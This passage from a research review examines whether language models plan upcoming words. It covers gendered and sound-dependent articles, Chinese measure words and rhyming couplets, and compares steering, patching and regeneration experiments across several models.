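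The results were much weaker. The models usually wrote "el" when it was right, though none did so every time. Larger models did better with "la", but none wrote it in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. Only 54% of the nouns in the collection are masculine, so a strong default explains the errors less easily than it does with "an" or "is". Spanish also offers clues that English doesn't. The octopus sentence opens with "El animal", so a model could get the later article right by repeating the first one, without looking ahead.

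Zeroing or multiplying the features for the coming noun had little effect on the article. Hanna and Ameisen think this is mainly because few such features were active. Those they did find responded to the English word. A feature for "octopus" can represent what the model is about to name, but English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the model still needs the information that the Spanish word is masculine. Meaning alone doesn't determine gender. A computer, for example, is "el ordenador" in Spain and "la computadora" in much of Latin America.

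The researchers suspect that Qwen-3 is not very good at languages other than English and Chinese. If so, the experiment is better evidence of these models' ability in Spanish than of whether gender agreement can involve planning.

Gender agreement can be inconsistent even when the noun is already in the text. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, studied how six models choose among the German forms of "the", which depend on both gender and case. The models could use the text on both sides of the article, so the study did not test whether they anticipate a later noun. The researchers trained a change to a model's parameters that would swap one article for another in a single combination of gender and case, such as masculine "der" for feminine "die" in the subject of a sentence. The change often affected articles in unrelated combinations too. Drechsel and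 colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations and not on one abstract rule. Such a model could anticipate a noun correctly and still not reliably choose the right article for it.

### French and Italian articles that depend on sound

Kim and Lee had more success in French and Italian, where they tested sound rather than gender. French "le" and "la" both shorten to "l'" before a vowel sound, as in "l'école" ("the school"). They treated "le" and "la" as one class, so the model's choice between masculine and feminine didn't matter. In Italian they compared "un" and "uno", two masculine forms of "a". The choice depends on how the next word begins, as in "un libro" ("a book") and "uno studente" ("a student").

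They repeated their English forecasting and steering experiments on Lucie, a French model, and Minerva, an Italian one, each with 7 billion parameters.

| | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Actual next word among the top five forecasts | 94.8% | 91.4% |
| The same at random positions | 57.0% | 36.9% |
| Articles that changed after steering | 74.9% | 66.3% |

The forecasts are about as good as in English, but steering changed fewer articles. It again worked best in the last few layers, so it may have changed the article directly, as in English. Kim and Lee again kept only passages that the model had predicted correctly, so their figures can't be compared with the Spanish scores, which count every failure.

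The Italian result is evidence that the models can learn sound classes other than vowels and consonants and connect them to an article. "Libro" takes "un" and "studente" takes "uno", although both nouns begin with a consonant.

Korean and Turkish also have endings that vary with sound, but these endings come after the noun. Korean marks the object of a verb with "-eul" after a final consonant and "-reul" after a vowel, and Turkish has "evde" for "at home" but "okulda" for "at school". Kim and Lee found that changing the sound component of an invented noun changed the ending that a model chose. The noun is already in the text when the model chooses the ending, and attention can draw on it, so the model has nothing to forecast. Kim and Lee therefore left both languages out of their forecasting experiment.

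### Chinese measure words

English speakers say "three loaves of bread" and "forty head of cattle". In Chinese, nearly every counted noun needs a word like "loaves" or "head", known as a measure word or classifier. The classifier comes between the number and the noun, so a model has to choose it before writing the noun.

A measure word carries much more information about the later noun than an article does. "An" indicates only that a vowel sound follows, while the Chinese measure word meaning "head" narrows the noun to livestock and a few other animals. A model that picks it correctly must be predicting a fairly specific kind of noun.

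Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that stop just before the measure word. In one, a woman hears singing from a cage and finds a bird inside. In another, an artist has created twelve paintings. They chose sentences on which at least the larger models gave the expected measure word, so the experiment can show how models succeed but not how often.

Features for "bird" and "painting" were active before the measure word in those sentences. Many of the models' computations also involved features that promote measure words in general, but often lacked features for a particular measure word. For every pair of the ten sentences, the researchers then weakened the noun features of one sentence and added those of the other. The measure word changed to the one the model had written for the other sentence in 20% to 52.2% of cases, and the rate generally rose with model size.

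When Hanna and Ameisen blocked the effect of the noun features on all later features, the success rate fell by about half. The same restriction had removed most of the effect with English articles. They suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun feature promotes them directly. The model would then need only a general push towards writing some measure word, without a separate step to work out which one fits the noun.

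Scoring these choices is also harder than scoring articles, because a noun can have more than one acceptable measure word. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From BERT to LLMs*, give the example of nouns for people, which can take either a general measure word or a polite one. In their test, with 172 possible measure words, Qwen-3 8B preferred the one in the original sentence only 39% of the time, against 62% for BERT, which reads the text on both sides of a blank. The researchers scored Qwen-3 on whole sentences, including the noun, so its low score doesn't show a failure to look ahead. But because several measure words can suit the same noun, some of the swaps that Hanna and Ameisen counted as failures may have produced a different measure word that also suits the new noun.

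### Why success on one kind of agreement doesn't carry over

Even within one family of models, the results differ a good deal between tasks.

| Form to predict | Share of examples | Results for Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|
| "an" | 23% | reliable only from 14B |
| "is" | 22% (estimated) | perfect from 8B |
| "la" | 46% | improves with size, never above 60% |

The 8B version is perfect at "is" but unreliable at "an", although the two are about equally rare in the test, which suggests that models don't have one general ability to prepare for a later word. Models also fail at different steps in different tasks. The small models can do the subtraction but seldom connect it to the verb, whereas in Spanish the models often have no active feature for the noun.

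The base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better at "an" than the versions trained to follow instructions, but the instruction-trained versions were better at "is", and only they became reliable at it. The base versions could also do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the amount of mathematics in instruction training.

They conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting where the construction is common and mistakes are heavily penalized. Ordinary training penalizes such mistakes fairly lightly. If a model expects "are" where the training text has "is", it is penalized a little on that one token, and the text then supplies the right verb before the model has to predict the number. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it by training models on different mixtures of text.

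Agreement tests provide little evidence about longer distances in any language, because the agreeing word nearly always comes directly before the target. "L'école" is a slight exception, since Lucie writes "l'" as two tokens, but the apostrophe follows automatically from the "l". To test whether a later word can influence more than the word just before it, researchers need tests in which the model chooses several words leading up to it.

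## Rhyming couplets: does the second line lead up to its rhyme?

A couplet allows a test over a longer distance because the model writes most of a line between the cue and the target. In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. If a model has chosen its rhyme at the break, that choice can influence all the words in between, and those words should make the rhyme easier to predict even when the first line is missing.

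### How researchers score a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen used a program that looks up the last word of each line in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which lists the sounds of English words. The program checks whether the vowel and final consonants match, as they do in "root" and "fruit". They also counted rhymes that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". The table below shows the results under both rules for the lines that six Qwen-3 models wrote after "Whispers of wind through the emerald trees".

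| Qwen-3 version | Second line | Rhyme with "trees" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | The moonlight dances on the water's edge. | none |
| 1.7B | Soft as dreams, they drift and sigh. | none |
| 4B | Singing the hush of a summer breeze. | exact |
| 8B | Sing a lullaby to the sleeping breeze. | exact |
| 14B | Softly they sing as the daylight decreases. | not exact |
| 32B | Singing soft lullabies to the leaves. | vowel only |

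Whether "decreases" counts as a vowel-only rhyme depends on which of its vowels the program compares.

This method can reject good rhymes and accept bad ones. The dictionary doesn't cover every valid rhyme, and Ma and Rui warn that the gaps may affect some sounds more than others. A program that looks only at the last word could also reject the carrot couplet, because it would compare "it" with "rabbit" and ignore "grab". A model can also pass by repeating the cue word. In a test of Chinese rhyme in *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) saw models copy the end of the line they were supposed to rhyme with, and disqualified those answers.

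Language models are also unreliable at identifying rhymes. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) compared the rhymes that Claude, GPT and other models found in poems with those marked by human annotators. A dedicated rhyme-detection program did better than every model in all seven languages tested. The models sometimes defaulted to a common rhyme scheme and paired words that don't rhyme.

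### How often models rhyme

To measure rhyming rates, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, such as first love and wildlife. They used new lines to avoid couplets the models had memorized. Each model wrote a second line for each first line, using greedy sampling and no reasoning beforehand. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, and about 80% when a shared vowel counted as a rhyme. The 8B model exceeded 70% on the looser measure, and smaller models rhymed less often.

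Maar and colleagues likewise found that larger models rhyme more consistently, and that instruction-tuned models do better than base versions. But the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen-3 8B, so size isn't the only factor.

The prompt can matter even more. Jacopin found that Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when he gave it a single line to continue. It rhymed 78% of the time when another couplet with a different rhyme came first, rising to 81% when he marked the target words with the web-page code for strong emphasis. A low rate may therefore mean only that the prompt didn't make clear that a rhyme should follow.

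Results for stronger models are mixed and come mainly from other languages and tasks. *PhonologyBench* (2024) found language models 17% behind humans at producing a word that rhymes with a given one. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) tested Claude 3.7, Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o on rhymed verse in Greek. Without help, at most 4% of their poems were valid. When a program checked the sounds and had the model try again, the share rose to 73.1% for Claude 3.7, 42.3% for GPT-4o and 34.6% for Claude 4.5. The Greek work distinguishes several types of rhyme, so its standard is probably stricter than a match between final sounds.

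### Looking back at the first line

A model could rhyme often without planning, since it can look back at the cue when it reaches the end of the second line.

Hanna and Ameisen examined up to 100 correct couplets per Qwen-3 model and found roughly this process in the larger models. The model starts the second line with little sign of planning. Features that respond to the approaching end of the line then make the model attend to the end of the first line and pick up the rhyme sound. In their example couplet, this begins about halfway through the second line, so the sound could still influence a few words before the rhyme, even if it had no effect at the line break.

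Some second lines rhyme but barely make sense, which is consistent with the model choosing the rhyming word late. Maar and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Two of the continuations were "And stood for ages, strong against the trick" and "And stood for years, a testament to stick". In the second, "a testament to" doesn't prepare for "stick". After a line that ended in "weep", the same model wrote "For unspoken sorrows, secrets they gently keep", where "secrets" leads naturally to "keep". The comparison is not entirely fair, because few words that rhyme with "brick" suit a line about a house, and a model that had chosen "stick" in advance might also have had trouble leading up to it.

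Approximate rhymes are similarly ambiguous. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) treats exact rhyme as a constraint on the complete line, which ordinary token-by-token sampling does not generally satisfy. An improvising model can reach the last word of a line, find that no exact rhyme fits the words before it, and write an approximate one. But a model that had planned its ending could also write "leaves" after "trees" if it represents the sounds of those words imprecisely.

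### Removing the first line

The regeneration test of Maar and colleagues makes looking back impossible. Their example uses another continuation of the line about the brick house, "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The procedure has four steps:

1. Delete the first line and the heading "A rhyming couplet:", so that nothing calls for a rhyme.
2. Delete the last word, "trick".
3. Give the same model the remaining words, "And stood for years, enduring every", and let it write the next word.
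4. Check whether the new word belongs to the original rhyme family, which is the set of words that rhyme with "brick".

The model doesn't have to write "trick" again, since any word in the family counts. If it originally wrote these six words without regard to rhyme, they should make a word from the family no more likely than a similar line about a house would. The test relies on averages over many lines because a single line can't show much. In this line, "storm" fits better than "trick", so the model might well fail even if the rhyme had influenced some of the earlier words.

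For the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of 10 rhyme families, including "-ight", "-oat" and "-ake". Maar and colleagues used 85 lines per family to compute steering vectors and the other 20 for testing. Each of the 23 models from their article experiment wrote 50 second lines for every test line, so each model produced 1,000 couplets per family and 10,000 in total. But the results for each family depend on only 20 different first lines.

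### What counts as chance

A model will sometimes write a word from the right family by chance, especially if the family contains common words. Maar and colleagues use the other nine families to estimate how often this happens. For a line from a couplet in "-ight", they count how often the refilled word belongs to "-oat", "-ake" and so on, and average the results.

Let R(f, g) be the share of lines written after a cue from family f that the model refills with a word from family g. Then

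score = the average of R(f, f) over all families

chance = the average of R(f, g) over all pairs in which g differs from f

Here is an invented example with only two families:

| Cue of the original couplet | Refilled with "-ight" | Refilled with "-oat" |
|---|---|---|
| "-ight" | 20% | 1% |
| "-oat" | 12% | 3% |

The score is (20 + 3) / 2 = 11.5%, and chance is (1 + 12) / 2 = 6.5%. "-ight" words are common in both rows, which raises the score and the chance level alike, so it doesn't create the difference between them. The calculation works only for the average over all families. For "-ight" alone, the 20% should be compared with the 12% of "-oat" lines that the model refilled with an "-ight" word. Comparing it with the 1% would greatly exaggerate the effect.

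All 23 models scored above chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that the models write second lines that make the intended rhyme more likely, which is their criterion for successful backward planning. The results changed little when they kept only first lines whose last word is a single token in every model. They also refilled every second line, whether or not it had originally rhymed. Hanna and Ameisen point out that using only successful couplets inflated one of the scores in their own related test.

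A model can score above chance with very little planning. If one line in ten strongly suggested its rhyme and the other nine didn't hint at it, the average would exceed chance even though the model had improvised nearly all of its lines. This may be why Maar and colleagues find planning in every model they tested, including several Qwen-3 models, while Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in couplets by Qwen-3.

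### Shared subjects

As in the carrot couplet, a second line may point to the right rhyme only because it has the same subject as the first. Claude wrote each first line to end on a word from a given family, so the line's subject and rhyme are connected. A line ending in "night", for example, could lead to a second line about darkness that ends in "light", even in a poem without rhyme. Comparing the refilled words with other families doesn't remove this effect, because those families are tied to different subjects.

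One control would be to have the same model continue the same first lines in prose or unrhymed verse, then delete the last word and let the model refill it. If the new words still favored the first line's rhyme family, the likely cause would be the subject the lines share. Only a stronger preference in rhymed couplets would be evidence that the rhyme shaped the line.

This control would also help compare models. An instruction-tuned model may write more predictable text and so restore its own last word more often, whether or not the line is meant to rhyme. In that case, its higher score in the regeneration test wouldn't necessarily mean it plans more.

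A stricter control would keep the subject constant and change the rhyme sound. Ma and Rui wrote pairs of first lines that do this, for an experiment that alters hidden states. The lines in one pair end "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". The same pairs could be used in the regeneration test. If the refilled words rhymed with "fright" more often when the original couplet had "fright" than when it had "fear", the subject could explain little of the difference.

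### Stock pairs

Some rhymes are so common that the two words suggest each other even without a need to rhyme. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models of up to 32 billion parameters write more than 1.1 million poems. Each model used between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. The most common 1% of those pairs accounted for 30.7% to 49.8% of all uses, compared with 11.87% in a collection of 1,442 published poems by humans. Part of that gap is probably due to the human collection being much smaller, since most pairs appear only once or twice in a small collection.

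The same study found "light" in more than 40% of each model's poems. A model trained on many poems that rhyme "light" with "night" may follow a line about light with familiar phrases about darkness. After a line ending in "light", Qwen-3 14B wrote "A heart once whole now fractured, lost in endless, silent night". A reader could guess the last word without seeing the first line. The model may have written "endless, silent" because it had already chosen "night", or because poems usually use these words after a line about fading light.

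To reduce this problem, researchers could leave out each model's most frequent pairs and check whether the remaining couplets still score above chance. They could also choose cue words with little connection in meaning to their rhymes. Maar and colleagues replaced some sets of first lines in which too many lines ended on the same word, but they describe this step only for the lines used to compute steering vectors. If many of the test lines in a family end on one word, a single stock pair could strongly affect that family's score.

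### Set phrases at the end of the line

Suppose a model writes most of the line without using the rhyme, then uses the earlier word "light" to choose the ending "in the night". If we delete "night", the words "in the" still make "night" a likely choice. The line passes the test, although the rhyme influenced only the two words before "night".

Hanna and Ameisen found possible examples of this in Qwen-3 14B. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for the word "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They suggest that the model may use such features to plan short phrases but not whole lines. This would count as planning under their definition, but the model would be looking only two tokens ahead.

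To find out how much of the effect comes from such phrases, researchers could remove the last two words of the second line, then the last three, and so on, and have the model complete it each time without the first line in the prompt. If the tendency towards the right family disappears once "in the" is gone, the rhyme influenced only the end of the line. If the tendency remains when only the first few words are left, the influence started much earlier. Researchers would still need the subject controls, because an early word can suggest a subject as well as a rhyme.

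Without the first line, the model may write a long sentence instead of a line of verse, so the researchers would need a rule for where the line ends, such as a fixed number of words.

### Resampling from successive points

A second kind of resampling keeps the first line and asks when the model settles on one particular rhyming word. Researchers would stop a finished line after each word, sample several hundred continuations from that point and count how they end. Maar and colleagues refill only the last word, and their measure of where a line begins to change depends on steering. For the carrot couplet, the results might look like this, with invented numbers:

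| Text kept from the second line | Ends in "rabbit" | Ends in "habit" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| His hunger was | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| His hunger was like | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| His hunger was like a starving | 98% | 0% | 2% |

In this example, the choice between "rabbit" and "habit" narrows at "like". The total for the two words is high from the start, but an improvising model could produce the same total.

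The individual percentages are more informative because randomness enters only when the sampling rule picks a token. The hidden state at the line break is therefore the same in every sample, so it can't select "rabbit" in one and "habit" in another. If the endings are evenly split, that state did not firmly commit the model to either word, though it may have limited the choice to those two.

Maar and colleagues measured how often a couplet's first line led to a particular rhyme word, before any of the second line was written. They asked Claude for 20 couplets ending in "night" and 20 ending in "light", with first lines that strongly suggested the final word. They sampled 500 second lines for each first line. Only a handful of the first lines led to the intended word at least 80% of the time, so most left the ending fairly open even though they were meant to suggest one word.

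A narrow result is harder to interpret, because the first line alone may make "rabbit" the obvious ending. The jump at "like" in the invented table is also ambiguous. The model may have given "like" a high probability because a comparison would lead to "rabbit", or it may have written "like" for some other reason, after which "rabbit" was the rhyme that fitted best. Both explanations would produce the same percentages. To tell them apart, researchers have to change which rhyme the model expects before it writes "like" and see whether "like" changes too.

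## Rhyming couplets: what happens when the expected rhyme is changed inside the model

Lindsey and colleagues ran that experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they altered the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and had the model rewrite the second line. Other researchers have since tried similar changes in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their conclusions range from every model planning its rhymes to models improvising them, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in which token they changed.

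### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To find the features, Lindsey and colleagues built a stand-in for the model. The stand-in keeps the model's original attention patterns, but a transcoder with 30 million features replaces the components that process each position separately. In the stand-in, researchers can calculate how much each feature adds to any later feature or to the output. They worked backwards from "rabbit" at the end of the line to map the features that contributed to it, and they call this map an attribution graph.

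Important parts of the graph pass through the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. Features at "it", the end of the cue, activate features for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et", which in turn activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The "rabbit" features then contribute to others, at the last token before the rhyme, that promote "rabbit" as the next word. The researchers had expected the graph to show improvisation, with features for the rhyme sound and features for the meaning of the line coming together just before "rabbit".

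The stand-in reproduces the real model imperfectly, so the graph is only a hypothesis about how Claude works. To test it, the researchers intervened on Claude itself. Changing the rhyme and word features at the line break strongly affected the probability of the last word. To check whether the position mattered, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

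These results show that the model plans ahead, but it could still have chosen the words leading up to "rabbit" without regard to it. The researchers therefore traced a second graph from the word "like". The same "rabbit" features were active, and they promoted features for comparisons, which usually respond just before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the comparison disappeared and the model wrote the line about "a powerful habit".

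The two versions of the line both begin "His hunger was", which can lead to either ending. The first word that depended on the target was "like", so this experiment demonstrates a lookahead distance of three words, from "like" to the target, although the features were active before the first word of the line.

Lindsey and colleagues also injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line on the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injected features overrode the rhyme, which they could not have done by only strengthening a sound.

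Some of the new lines lead naturally to their endings. A line about books became one in which the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". Other lines barely prepare for the ending, such as one about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% figure counts only endings, so it measures forward planning but not how often the earlier words suited the new ending. One of the listed successes ends in "a timid hare", which suggests either that the feature represents the idea of a rabbit as well as the word or that the scoring was lenient.

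The suppression is also better evidence than an injection of what Claude does when nobody interferes, because it removed a word that the model had put at the line break itself. An injection shows that the model can build a line towards a word that researchers put there.

The paper reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Across all the tasks studied, its graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and it describes its published examples as a biased sample that proves only that certain mechanisms exist. The test of different positions and the graph for "like" both come from the carrot couplet. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that the paper gives no figure for the strength of the steering. He also notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the result from start to finish, because both the model and the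 transcoder are proprietary.

### The same couplet in Gemma 2 2B

Nainani and colleagues investigated how the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B came to write "a crunchy habit" after the same first line. They looked for features that meet two criteria. The first, future-token encoding, requires a later word, the target, to be among the tokens that the feature's output vector promotes most. The second, precursor influence, requires that suppressing the feature both removes the target and changes the words leading up to it. A feature that meets the first criterion but affects the output only immediately before the target counts as improvisation.

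They ran the test on the tokens before "habit" and found no features that met both criteria. They then examined by hand the roughly 26,000 feature activations that best explained the choice of "habit". One group responded to pieces of sound such as "et", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". A habit is something one feels compelled to do, so the two groups together suggest the word. But the features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last position, and suppressing them didn't change the earlier words. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this process in Claude, with the rhyme chosen only at the end of the line.

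The procedure can detect planning in Gemma 2 2B, so the negative result for the couplet doesn't come from a test that always comes out negative. When the model wrote code to sort a list of records by their second entry, it put a comma after the list's name, eight tokens before the "1" that selects that entry. Suppressing features for "1" made the model close the bracket instead, and the "1" never appeared.

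The first criterion requires features that promote a particular later token, so it could miss some kinds of plan. A model that had settled on a rhyme sound but not a word might have no such features and would count as improvising. The detailed result also covers only one couplet, and Nainani and colleagues call improvisation their working hypothesis.

### Changing the hidden state of the cue word

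Maar and colleagues worked with rhyme families instead of single words, which made it easier to test many models. For 20 ordered pairs of families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they added the steering vector at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. They counted how often the second line ended with a word from the new family.

Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. Most of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed with the original cue. The rate was substantially lower only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were already the worst at rhyming. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

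Maar and colleagues conclude from this and the regeneration test that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with 1 billion parameters or more. The steering result alone only weakly supports that conclusion. Adding the vector at the cue word may have much the same effect as replacing "wing" with "night" in the text, in which case even an improvising model would rhyme with "night".

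The layers where the intervention works support this reading. A hidden state in the first few layers mostly represents the word at that position, because the model has done little processing by then. Maar and colleagues report that steering at the last word usually works in the lower layers. Ma and Rui replaced the cue word's whole hidden state instead of adding a vector. The five successful examples they print come from layers 0, 1, 1, 2 and 10 of their models.

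The definition of forward planning makes the problem worse because the model only has to represent some property of the later word, which can be just its rhyme sound. The cue word has the same sound, and every model that rhymes uses that sound, so a model that improvises all its rhymes would pass this half of the test.

### Changing the line break

If researchers change only the hidden states at the line break, the word "wing" and the hidden states at its position stay the same. A model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the line, by looking back at the earlier text, will still find the original rhyme. If the ending changes anyway, the model must be using information stored at the line break.

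Ma and Rui first tested whether the hidden state at the line break contains information about the last word of the second line. Using 1,000 couplets, they trained one probe to predict that word from the hidden state at the line break and another to predict it from the hidden state at the first token of the second line. If the model only gathered context as it went along, the later position should be at least as informative.

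The line break was more informative in the larger models. In the Gemma 3 models, the difference in accuracy grew with size, from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen-3 and Llama 3 families, it was clearly above zero for the largest model but not for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

To test whether the models use this information, the researchers wrote five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied hidden states from one prompt into the other, sampled 20 versions of the second line for each pair, and counted how many rhymed with the word in the prompt the states came from. The table shows the results of replacing the states at one token in every layer.

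| Model | Cue word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten smaller models tested, replacing the line break produced the other rhyme at most 7% of the time. Gemma 3 27B was the only exception. Replacing the line break in its best single layer redirected 63% of lines to the other rhyme, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78%. The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, whose individual rates ranged from 40 to 90%.

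In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the activations at the cue word changes the rhyme in the early layers, but loses most of its effect around layer 30. Replacing the activations at the line break starts to work at about the same depth, a shift Ma and Rui call a handoff. They leave open whether the model uses the line break in normal writing or only responds to the activations they insert there. The handoff makes normal use more likely, because in the later layers the model no longer depends much on the cue word's position.

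The researchers traced the handoff to five attention heads. An attention layer contains many heads, each with its own pattern of reading from earlier positions. At the line break, three of these five heads direct 95 to 99% of their attention to the cue word. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, but replacing all five redirected 46% of lines. In a stricter test, they changed only the information that passed from the cue word through these heads to the line break. This redirected 57% of lines, 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Intervening on randomly chosen heads had no effect.

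Ma and Rui used steering vectors as a cross-check and found the same difference between Gemma 3 27B and the largest Qwen and Llama models. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break has a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and Ma and Rui tested only the second of these. The two papers' measurements at the line break largely agree, although Maar and colleagues describe planning as universal and Ma and Rui describe it as an exception found in one model.

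### Small models at the line break

Jacopin looked for the Claude result in four open base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In his earlier work, steering had succeeded only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. In his new controls, randomly chosen features also had their largest effect there in most trials, each promoting its own word. A feature injected at the last token has a direct path to the output, so the position of the largest effect shows where an intervention works best, not where the model chose its rhyme.

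He then injected features for rhyming words at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one set of 720 lines, the injected word was the first word in 703, and steering didn't change the rhyme at the end. The feature seems to have made these small models write the word immediately. Claude, by contrast, put the injected word at the end of the line and often wrote something that led up to it.

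The difference may come partly from how the features were chosen. Jacopin looked for output vectors that promote a rhyming word, while Anthropic traced its features from finished poems. To avoid relying on features, he replaced the entire hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a poem whose previous line had a different rhyme. With the replacement, 11 of 1,260 lines ended with the other rhyme, compared with 4 without it. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of about 1.4%. Jacopin regards this as a limit on how far the Claude result extends to small models, not as a refutation of it.

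### Does the new lead-up suit the new rhyme?

Maar and colleagues applied their regeneration test to steered lines to address the suspicion that steering changes only the last word. After steering the line about the bird's wing towards "-ight", for instance, they would turn the steering off and let the model complete "Soaring above bathed in a golden" without the first line. If steering had changed only the last word, the earlier words would still lead towards "sing", and the model should seldom complete them with a word ending in "-ight".

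Steered lines regained the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines regained the original one. In Gemma 3 27B, this held for individual rhyme families as well as on average. Steering must therefore have also changed the earlier words in the line to suit the new rhyme.

The result doesn't distinguish a changed plan from a changed cue. If the vector at "wing" has the same effect as a different cue word, the model will write a lead-up for that word, as it would in an ordinary couplet. But the result does reduce the problem of shared subjects. The first line is still about a bird's wing and the new rhyme comes from the vector, so the rest of that line can't explain why the second now leads to "-ight". The vector probably carries some subject matter too, because it is an average over lines that end in words like "night" and "light".

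Hanna and Ameisen reached a different conclusion about the Qwen-3 models, which represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. They suppressed such features at the end of the first line by multiplying them by −3, and added the rhyme features of a randomly chosen couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models wrote an exact rhyme with the new sound in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% if a shared vowel counted as a rhyme. This is a moderate success, since the 14B model normally rhymed exactly in only about 60% of couplets.

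The words before the rhyme also changed. To test whether these changes were useful, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered second line, then had the model complete each one with the first line still in place.

| Lead-up | Steering during completion | Rhyme counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | on | new | about the same as the next row |
| steered | on | new | about the same as the row above |
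| original | off | original | nearly 100% |
| steered | off | original | nearly 60% |

The model found the new rhyme no more often after the steered lead-up than after the original one, so the steered lead-up does not seem to have prepared for it. The comparison in the last two rows is unfair, though it seems to suggest that the original lead-up had prepared for the original rhyme. The researchers used only couplets that had rhymed, so the model mostly repeated its earlier success when given its own words again. They conclude that Qwen-3 plans forward in couplets but shows no strong backward planning, though results for the 8B and 14B versions slightly favour backward planning.

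The regeneration test would detect a small advantage of the new lead-up that the Qwen-3 test could miss. In the Qwen-3 test, the steering stays on and the first line remains in the context, so the model may produce a word with the new rhyme whatever lead-up comes before it. In the regeneration test, the model has only the lead-up. The method for finding rhyme features in Qwen-3 also missed a fair number of them, which would weaken the steering. Maar and colleagues calculated their vectors from 85 first lines per family, which should change the rhyme more cleanly.

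Both results would fit a model that prepares weakly for the rhyme in the last few words. Maar and colleagues examined four couplets that Gemma 2 9B wrote with steering applied at the line break. They chose points around the middle of the second line where steering had strongly changed the next word.

| Text before the change | Unsteered ending | Steered ending | Effect from two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
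| "And stood for years, enduring" | "every trick" | "sun and rain" | 89% |
| "Now he's laid upon the floor," | "in vain" | "quite sick" | 59% |
| "Soaring above" | "where true joy will sing" | "bathed in golden light" | 93% |
| "Echoing whispers of legends, though the" | "day and the night" | "the ages they sing" | 66% |

The last column gives the share of the steering effect that remained when the researchers turned off the steering and changed only the outputs of two attention heads. These heads attend to the cue word and the line break throughout the second line, but they usually affect word choice noticeably only towards the end.

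In the steered endings, the first new word comes one to three words before the rhyme. "Sun and rain" follows "enduring" much more naturally than "rain" alone would, and "golden" leads into "light". The model does prepare for the rhyme in these examples, but only within a short phrase of the line. Four selected examples can't establish a typical distance, though they are consistent with the results for Qwen-3, where the model turns back to the first line about halfway through the second.

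### A copied cue or a chosen word

The line break is a better place than the cue word to look for a plan, but changing the rhyme by intervening there doesn't prove that the model has one. In Gemma 3 27B, the five heads copy information from the cue word to the line break, though this information may be only the sound that the next line has to rhyme with. In that case, the model would have moved the rhyme constraint one or two tokens along without choosing a word that satisfies it.

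The patching experiment can't rule this out, because Ma and Rui counted the final rhymes and didn't test the words before them. Their prompts also supplied the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Maar and colleagues provide evidence about the earlier words in this model. Their planning measures gave similar results whether they steered at the line break or at the cue word. Together, the two papers make a good case that Gemma 3 27B stores a rhyme sound at the line break and that this sound influences some of the words before the rhyme. That meets the definition of commitment to a narrow class of words, at least for part of the line.

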